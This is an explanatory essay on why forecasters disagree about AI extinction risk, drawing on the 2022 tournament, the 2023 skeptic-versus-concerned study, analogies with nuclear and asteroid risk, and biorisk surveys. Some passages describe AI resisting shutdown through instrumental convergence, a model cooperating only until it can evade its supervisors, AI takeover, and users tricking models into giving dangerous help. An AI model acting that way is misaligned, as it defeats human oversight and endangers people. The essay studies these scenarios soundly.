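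The estimates depended partly on when forecasters expected human-level AI to arrive. In the organizers' follow-up survey, assuming it would arrive by 2070 more than quadrupled the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, to 1%, but also tripled the AI experts' median, from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank only from a factor of nine to six. It shrank much further when the deadline moved to 2200, with medians of 3% and 7%.

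The follow-up question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. In the tournament itself, the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts from all fields. Some of the apparent effect of assuming advanced AI may therefore come from leaving out the words "caused by AI". This does not affect the comparison between 2100 and 2200, since both used the same wording.

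### The complaints about 2022

Rosenberg and colleagues collected criticisms from several readers and participants who blamed the quality of the debate. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also felt badly prepared because he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw comments and chat messages dwindle over the months.

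Readers who replied to the institute's announcement gave similar accounts. One noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A participant recalled spending 90 minutes on one early pandemic forecast. Feedback from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates often took more than a week, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. Another participant had wanted to set up calls because they had never seen a comment thread lead to a conversation in which both people learned something. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made everyone more stubborn.

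The complaint about expertise is weaker, because the institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading university and company labs, and McCluskey may not have shared a team with any of them. But the complaints about time and format come from participants, and the dropout figures support them. If poor engagement was the main obstacle, longer and livelier argument with better advocates should have narrowed the gap.

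### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned

The 2023 study was designed to test this through an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. It ran from April 1 to May 31. From the tournament, the organizers chose 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had argued well. For the concerned group, they looked for 11 people likely to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended candidates, and the organizers then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew AI. Several of those they chose had strong forecasting records.

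The skeptics began with homework, including *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why advanced AI might arrive soon and transform the world. Most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The two groups debated on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarize the other's position. The median skeptic worked 80 hours over the eight weeks, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

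Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of the funder's researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. If humans went extinct, the panel would be hypothetical. A future in which all humans choose to become digital would not count as a catastrophe.

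| Group | Time | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001–3% |
| Skeptics | End | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | Start | 28.4% | 25% | 4–65% |
| Concerned | End | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The two groups' ranges never overlapped, although the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group ended up close, at 2% and 2.4%. The medians remained far apart. For them to meet, with both groups changing their odds by the same factor, that factor would have had to be about 18. The concerned group's median odds fell from 1:3 to 1:4, a factor of 1.3, and the skeptics' rose by a factor of 1.2. The skeptics' mean fell, so whether they moved toward the concerned group depends on which average one uses.

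### Why some forecasts moved

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and during the study many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the danger. One participant cited this shift in opinion as part of the reason for halving an estimate of 60%. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and concluding that at least the European Union and the United States would probably adopt some rules that meaningfully reduced the risk.

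Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and one did not explain the change. So at most three of the six might have changed their estimates because of something a skeptic said. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.

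The drop from 25% to 20% is therefore weak evidence that argument works. Much of it would probably have happened if the concerned participants had spent those two months reading the news instead of arguing. The drop is also a little odd, because concerned participants often expected their estimates to change very little when the organizers asked about the effects of particular policies.

### Could each side state the other's case?

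At the end of the study, the organizers asked both the skeptics and the concerned group for the three best arguments on each side. They could then compare the arguments each group gave for its own side with those the other group gave for it.

Both groups listed the same three main points when describing the skeptical case: many separate things would have to go wrong, killing every human is hard, and the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. Both also mentioned that people might manage to control dangerous systems. The skeptics added that there is too little evidence that AI would want to harm people on a large scale, and too little time before 2100. Neither of these points appears in the researchers' summary of the concerned group's answers.

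When describing the case for worry, both groups mentioned the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, the commercial pressure on developers to be careless, and the weakness of base rates as a guide to something so new. Both also mentioned instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, since these help with almost any goal. One skeptic, writing from the other side's point of view, complained that the skeptics had offered "no convincing argument as to why instrumental convergence shouldn't be an existential concern".

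A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list leaves out its first claim, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The omission might matter, because this claim reverses the skeptics' favorite argument. But only one concerned participant made the claim in the survey, so the skeptics had not overlooked something that everyone on the other side considered central.

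Rosenberg and colleagues judged how well the lists matched themselves. Having outsiders guess which lists came from believers and which from opponents would have been a harder test. The organizers also didn't ask participants whether they felt understood, and some volunteered that they did not. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, though three of the concerned and one skeptic were dissatisfied. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because someone can recite an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

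Even so, the study addresses much of the criticism of the 2022 study. The skeptics read the standard case for AI risk, questioned specialists and worked about ten hours a week on one subject, with advocates whom the funder's staff had recommended or approved. Their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger, a coauthor of both studies, says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. No one has tested that, but the participants who spent 80 hours showed no sign of converging.

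Participants in adversarial collaborations often fail to convert their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% said their beliefs had changed somewhat, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, but the participants in the AI study had no such experiment for the year 2100. Karger and colleagues suggest that people in no danger of being proved wrong may look mainly for evidence that confirms their views.

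### Where they agreed

The two sides nearly agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive. They defined it as AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

The two groups also gave similar forecasts for the very long run. At a participant's suggestion, the organizers asked about three bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The skeptics put the chance of at least one of these within 1,000 years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Their answers for shorter periods show that they spread this risk differently over time.

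| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

(Each entry is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100%.) The skeptics are more worried than the other side about what happens after 2100. Karger concludes that both sides are concerned about AI but disagree about when it will become dangerous. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, had often heard people say they were not worried because safety research or good government would solve the problem. She was struck that the skeptics instead seemed to expect the trouble to come later.

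But timing is only part of the disagreement, because the two groups had different disasters in mind. The skeptics' medians for extinction before 2100 through misuse, an AI's intention and accident add up to about 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6%. The concerned group's add up to 15.5%, nearly half of their 35%. The skeptics were somewhat more worried than the concerned group that people would misuse AI in ways that made life miserable (4% against 2%). So although the groups' estimates of 30% and 40% are close, the skeptics may mostly fear miserable lives or mass death, while the concerned group also fears extinction.

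### Where they parted

The organizers also asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and have as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Three skeptics answered "never".

In follow-up interviews and written comments, skeptics explained why they expected powerful AI by 2100 but human control until 2450. They said the last few percent of tasks might stay out of AI's reach for a long time, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. Some thought AI might remain a tool, as the internet has. Others expected that people would develop powerful AI but then decide not to deploy it widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave such limited deployment a 20% chance by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave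 it 4%.

The forecasts of economic growth suggest that the two sides agreed even less about powerful AI than it seemed. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, while the skeptics' was 2%, and every concerned participant gave a higher figure than every skeptic. Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some of the eight reasoned that an economy can only grow that fast if people have kept control of very capable systems. This disagreement did not follow the two camps, because the concerned group was split almost evenly.

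The sides disagreed about how likely a disaster was, not only about whether anyone would survive it. The organizers asked both groups for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. Of the final 167-fold gap on existential catastrophe, a factor of 32 therefore comes from disagreement about whether such a disaster would happen.

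The remaining factor of about five comes from disagreement over whether such a disaster would become existential. Comparing the medians suggests, very roughly, that skeptics thought one in eight would, while the concerned group thought five in eight would. One concerned participant reasoned that an AI willing to kill most people would have no particular reason to spare the rest and several reasons to kill them, such as ending resistance and taking their resources. A skeptic replied to such arguments by asking who had ever tried to exterminate every cockroach on Earth.

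### Two ways to reason about the unprecedented

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the dispute is partly about AI, but that much of it is about how to reason. One concerned participant described the skeptics' approach as "default-success", in which they list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities. The concerned group's approach was "default-failure", in which they list the things that must go right. For example, if extinction requires four independent steps with a 20% chance each, its probability is 0.16%. If survival depends on four independent safeguards that each have a 90% chance of holding, the probability that at least one fails is 34%. These results are about as far apart as the two groups' estimates, though none of the inputs seem extreme.

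The groups also started from different precedents. Skeptics argued that the world usually changes slowly and that people react to danger when they see it. The concerned group looked to cases where a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that a species would soon vanish after hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans could go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

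A third difference is that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while skeptics doubted that such arguments predict much. Readers of the institute's summary disputed whether this is a difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects, since otherwise it might be special pleading for a favorite idea. Another suggested that the difference follows from the positions themselves, because someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while someone who expects a break with it needs a theory to explain why. A third reader accepted that explanation but thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position requires them.

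The studies do not settle this, but tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens. This pattern hints that they disagreed with the others about how fragile the world is in general, not just about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the first 38 questions to resolve, so the tournament did not show which outlook produces better forecasts.

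Temperament might also matter. The skeptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, which made the organizers wonder whether they were more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. A reader of the tournament results similarly suggested that the experts who took part may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the end of the world, because experts had less reason than superforecasters to spend months on a forecasting contest. The institute has not published personality tests that would check these guesses.

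### Twenty-two people

The participants in the second study failed to converge, but that doesn't show how often informed people in general would, because the organizers chose participants who disagreed. The skeptics had already been through the tournament, and anyone whom those months of argument had persuaded to go above 1% was ineligible. The concerned participants were known for presenting their side well, and may be harder to persuade than people new to the subject.

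The skeptics were mainly superforecasters, and they worked more than twice as many hours as the other group, which was mainly AI specialists and researchers close to the effective altruism movement. With 11 people on each side, nobody can separate the effects of profession, social circle, temperament and method of reasoning. The study also had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating, so the effect of the debate is uncertain.

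People within each camp also disagreed with one another. At the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 20,000 times the lowest, a much larger ratio than that between the two camps' medians. Many participants called their own numbers very speculative, and one skeptic agreed with Tetlock's older opinion that long-range forecasts of this kind are very unreliable.

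## Why can neither past cases nor today's systems fix the number?

The 22 people in the 2023 study had no experiment that could prove one side wrong. Researchers who study other large dangers sometimes have one, and their estimates then tend to converge. Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because people have tested some of their effects and can only calculate others.

### What bomb tests settled

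On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but the bomb released 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the mistake to the lithium deuteride fuel, which added far more to the explosion than expected. The National Security Archive is more cautious and says that exactly how the scientists miscalculated remains classified.

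Whatever the cause, nobody could still believe the 6-megaton figure. Measurement also narrowed the estimates of how much radiation the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat had received from the fallout. Early estimates put their exposure at about 70 roentgens (a unit of radiation). Merril Eisenbud, the first health and safety chief of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the true dose might be 2, 10 or even 100 times higher. Later research put it at 290 roentgens, about four times the early figure.

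Engineers learned most of what they know about nuclear blast by exploding weapons, measuring the effects and calculating what those effects would do to buildings and people, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a report by scientists who advise the US government. The US military concentrated on blast and systematically understated the damage from fire. Cold War planners also neglected injuries from flying glass, although the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki broke windows over an area nearly 16 times as large as the area of serious structural damage. But researchers can correct such gaps by comparing the calculations with real explosions.

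### What they could not settle

Scientists have argued about nuclear winter for more than four decades. According to the theory, burning cities in a nuclear war would send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for years, cool the planet and ruin harvests. The National Academies note that Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Chernobyl accident can inform estimates for small and medium-sized events, but no past event shows what a large nuclear war would do.

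A National Academies committee reviewed the evidence at the request of the US Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee left out fallout and did no modeling of its own. It examined a chain of causes from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to harvests and societies. It considered climate modeling fairly robust but found that much less is known about how the weapons would be used, how fires would behave and how people would respond. Old city fires may be a poor guide to modern cities, which contain different materials. The committee also had to assume how much of its stockpile a country would fire, and it chose half, while some earlier studies had assumed all of it. It concluded that the uncertainties compound along the chain and rule out precise predictions for any given war.

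*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces most of the scientific dispute to one step in this chain, whether the fires would lift a great deal of soot into the upper atmosphere. Studies largely agree that that much soot there would cool the planet. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. In the 1980s the astrophysicist Carl Sagan and the weapons physicist Edward Teller led the two sides. Teller said there were too many uncertainties to know whether the climate would cool, but he did not deny that it might.

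Ross thinks that institutional interests have shaped these judgments, and he plainly favors the university scientists. But the argument could have lasted this long without such interests, because there has been no decisive test. Large wildfires have provided a partial one. Observers have documented soot above them absorbing sunlight, warming the surrounding air and rising into the stratosphere, as the theory requires. This supports one step of the theory, but it doesn't show that soot from burning cities would behave the same way. A United Nations panel is due to report on the whole question in 2027.

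### Why asteroid estimates agree better

No one has seen an asteroid kill a tenth of humanity either, but astronomers largely agree about how often it might happen because they have a continuous series of impacts to study, from the harmless to the enormous. *The threat from cosmic flotsam* (Boslough, 2024) describes a single mathematical pattern, a power law, that covers impacts across 13 orders of magnitude in energy. Objects a few meters wide explode in the atmosphere several times a year. Objects the size of the 20-meter meteor that injured more than a thousand people around Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 arrive about every 50 years. The chance of an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs hitting Earth is about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century.

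Astronomers can also look for asteroids before they arrive. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometer wide, of which there are only about 1,000. An early assessment put the average death toll from impacts at a few thousand people a year, almost all of it from very rare, very large impacts. The searches may have reduced that estimate to about 100 a year, because astronomers now know where most of the big asteroids are.

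Even asteroid experts disagree on some points. Fireball observations imply that objects roughly 10 meters wide strike about every two or three years, while telescope surveys imply one every 20 to 40 years. Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, counted 14 such impacts in 30 years, which fits the higher rate. They found no sign that a larger body had recently broken up near Earth and produced extra fragments, and they left the tenfold difference unexplained. Experts are also unsure how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. Boslough reports that newer simulations suggest a smaller one might be enough, which could offset some of the good news from the searches.

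More observation can narrow these disagreements. titotal points out that it is harder to say whether humanity would manage to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. That depends on people, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate it.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

With AI, the choice of past cases is itself in dispute. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* lists three reference classes that people have proposed: animal extinctions, earlier transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Another candidate is the set of technologies that people feared and survived. None of these comes with an agreed base rate, but a simple rule can show how far apart the results would be. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened in s out of n past cases, the probability that it will happen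 in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there are few cases. The estimates below apply the rule to rough counts for five possible classes.

| Reference class | Cases | How many ended in extinction | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries in which humans have existed | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Mammal species since the year 1500 | 6,500 | 100 | 1.6% |
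| Feared technologies (supposing there were 50) | 50 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Great economic transformations (farming and industry) | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Other human species that lived alongside ours, such as the Neanderthals | 4 | 4 | 83% |

The highest figure is about 2,500 times the lowest, and none of them should be called an estimate of AI risk. The figure based on feared technologies depends on how many are listed, since 10 would have given 8% and 100 would have given 1%. The 25% is based on only two economic transformations, so it comes mostly from Laplace's rule rather than from history. The 3,000 centuries of survival are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody would be here to count them if humanity had died out.

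A forecaster who cannot choose among the five classes might average them. The ordinary average is 22%, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 3%. The forecaster would then have to justify using one or the other, and past cases such as the history of mammals do not show which to use.

Tetlock defends using reference classes even for events that seemed to come from nowhere, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. The essay on unreliable probabilities accepts that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but argues that AI is much more unusual than Tetlock's examples. Its main objection is that none of the proposed classes is relevant to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This seems right as a criticism of any single base rate, but the classes may still help forecasters think of what could happen, as the essay also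 allows.

A survey from April and May 2026 gives some idea of how forecasters weigh such comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked the LEAP panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (where Silver puts electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans). The superforecasters' averages were almost the same, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

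So the two groups barely differ about how big a change AI will be. They may differ more about what a change of that size would do to people. If superforecasters thought that level 10 meant an 83% chance of going extinct as the Neanderthals did, that level alone would add about 7 percentage points to their estimate of extinction risk. Their median estimate in the 2022 tournament was 0.38%. The surveys were four years apart and had different participants, but it seems clear that most superforecasters do not think level 10 carries that risk.

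### A well-measured trend can still mislead

Terrorism seems better suited to estimates based on past cases, because there have been so many attacks. titotal uses a dataset of more than 13,000 incidents over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a power law, much as asteroid impacts do. Extrapolating this pattern from the deadliest recorded attacks to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years, but titotal advises against taking this number seriously.

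The recorded attacks cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the line has to continue for another seven. Its slope measures how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. If the line is steeper than expected over those seven orders of magnitude, the answer shrinks by

10^(7 × increase in slope)

If the slope is on average 0.43 steeper beyond the end of the data, extinction becomes 1,000 times less likely. Every recorded attack would still lie exactly on the original line, so the data could not reveal the change. The slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the 50 years. A difference of 1.5, continued over seven orders of magnitude, changes the estimated probability by a factor of about 30 billion.

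This problem is smaller for asteroids because astronomers can see the large ones through telescopes and do not have to infer their number from the small ones. Nobody can survey terrorist attacks that have not happened yet. The data on AI are even poorer. titotal notes that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would probably give a very low chance of extinction. That estimate would describe current technology, but people who worry about extinction are mostly worried about later systems.

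### Systems that nobody has built

Developers can test the models they have, but to apply the results to a future model, they need an assumption about what will change as models become more capable.

Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 tasks and it never tries to evade its supervisors. Laplace's rule puts the chance that it will do so on the next such task at about 1 in 10,000. One researcher finds this reassuring because they assume stronger models will behave in much the same way. Another thinks a model might cooperate only until evasion could succeed. Both theories predict a clean record for today's model. If they give that record the same probability, its likelihood ratio is 1, and neither researcher has a reason to change their estimate. They could learn more by testing a series of increasingly strong models, but the last model in the series would still be weaker than the ones they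 disagree about.

People who try to calculate AI risk in detail run into this gap even for nearer dangers, such as criminals using AI in cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from tests of how difficult a task a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can solve. It calls calculating real-world risk directly from these scores "not feasible" because the connection is too complex. Instead, experts infer what else a model could do if it could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, then give a best guess and a range for how much the model would help an attacker.

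It is not obvious who is good at making these estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, considers using superforecasters as a partial substitute for subject experts. But it treats as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model would help with even one step of a cyberattack.

Forecasters have tried to model when powerful AI will arrive. Several assume it will need roughly as much computation as a human brain, then estimate how much the brain uses. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls these assumptions far more tenuous than those behind asteroid estimates. It adds that even a perfect forecast of when powerful AI will arrive would not show whether people could control it.

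### The danger depends on the response

A risk estimate for AI also includes a forecast of how people will respond to the risk. Two forecasters might agree that AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took further precautions. If one expects precautions to prevent nine out of ten such catastrophes and the other expects them to prevent half, their final estimates will be 2% and 10%, even though they agree about the technology.

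Past cases are also a poor guide because people respond to forecasts, and their response can change the risk. Three of the concerned participants in the 2023 study lowered their estimates because governments and the public had begun to take warnings about AI seriously. If those warnings lead to good laws and nothing terrible happens, it will be hard to tell whether the original estimates were too high.

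The timing of any response is also uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. Panelists who expected an early restriction thought AI had already reached a dangerous level. Those who expected a late one thought that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate the use of a product rather than its release.

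### How much does the pace of progress explain?

Since so much depends on future systems, one might expect the whole dispute to come down to how quickly they will arrive. The LEAP experts' medians for a global catastrophe by 2100, 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, make it possible to check. For someone who accepts both figures and considers only these two scenarios, the overall risk is

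risk = 2% × (1 − q) + 10% × q

where q is the probability of rapid progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance gets 2.8%. Someone who gives it a 60% chance gets 6.8%. These two people have very different expectations about the next few years, and their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 2.4.

Even if the two camps were completely certain in opposite directions, their estimates would be 2% and 10%, which differ by a factor of five. In the 2023 study, the skeptics ended at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%, and no value of q produces either number. Existential catastrophe is a narrower outcome than the death of a tenth of humanity, which partly explains the skeptics' low estimate but makes the concerned group's high one harder to explain. Both camps must also disagree with the LEAP medians about how dangerous AI would be at a given pace.

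This calculation is rough because it leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario and because a whole panel's median need not match any one person's pair of answers. There is also no reliable value for q. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave slow progress a 28% chance, but this figure came from the question that panelists could read in two ways.

Direct forecasts of AI progress suggest the same conclusion. In the spring 2026 survey, the institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Superforecasters,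 who have usually given lower estimates of catastrophe, thus expect AGI slightly sooner. In 2023, too, the opposing camps nearly agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century.

### A risk on which the groups nearly agree

The two groups agree much more closely about one danger from AI, that it will help people cause an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar estimates.

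The experts could also put a number on the human response, at least for two specific safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from tricking models into giving dangerous help and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Several features of this question may have made agreement easier. The date was only a few years away, and the death toll was less than a thousandth of what a global catastrophe requires. The danger also came from people doing laboratory work that biologists already understand, so forecasters did not have to guess what goals a future AI might have. The study does not show which of these features mattered most, but the 2022 tournament offers a hint. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters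 gave a median of 1% and experts 0.85% for a global catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen, of which history has many examples. Superforecasters generally gave lower estimates than experts for the other biological risks.

Researchers can also test part of the danger. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. It randomly assigned some to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict these percentages, as they report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were 27% with AI and 12% without. Superforecasters came closest, with 16%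 and 8%, and virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%, although the groups of forecasters were small.

Before the results came out, the middle half of these forecasters' estimates for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Individuals therefore disagreed widely even though the group medians were similar. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their estimates fell into a notably narrower range, and the median dropped from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some may simply have moved closer to the others' forecasts. But participants in the 2023 study of AI risk also knew what others thought for eight weeks and hardly changed their estimates, so the trial probably contributed something that discussion alone could not.

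The forecasters agreed with one another but were wrong about how soon AI would advance. Most participants in the first biorisk study expected that no model would match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had estimated that this would raise the risk for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters later in 2025, using a somewhat broader definition of an outbreak, the median was still 0.3%.

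## Why do forecasters' track records not show whom to trust?

Someone who cannot judge the arguments about AI risk might still give more weight to the estimates of people whose earlier forecasts came true. Organizers find superforecasters this way. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the usual method, which is to ask thousands of forecasters 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months and pick the top 2%. Organizers need that many questions because luck has a large effect on the score for any one of them.

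Participants in the 2022 tournament answered questions about the next few years as well as about 2100. Once the outcomes of the near-term questions were known, the organizers could check whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about AI than the others.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose scores were about level with the bottom 3% of participants.

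Individual participants did not, however, beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did no better than the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. This kind of success means little for AI risk, because a rule of "no change" would give an AI catastrophe no chance even in the year one happened.

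Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The institute compared how likely each group had considered the results that AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
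| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each row favors the experts by a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which is strong evidence. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so multiplying the ratios mostly counts the same surprise several times.

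The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. AI experts may understand AI better, or experts may tend to expect too much progress in their own field and have done well on AI only because it happened to advance quickly.

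The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Some connection could have gone unnoticed, because with at most 169 participants, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would be hard to distinguish from chance, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly. But these scores don't support the claim that better forecasters give higher or lower estimates.

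One reason is that the two sides disagreed much less about the near future. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that people who were strongly concerned about AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If people disagree about 2100 but give similar answers about 2024, the events of 2024 will not show who is right about 2100.

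Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did, but this does not show that they also underestimated the danger. An AI winning an olympiad medal is evidence about the speed of progress, and only very indirectly about whether people will keep control. Superforecasters did raise their estimates of extinction when asked to assume that human-level AI arrives by 2070, but even then their median was only 1%.

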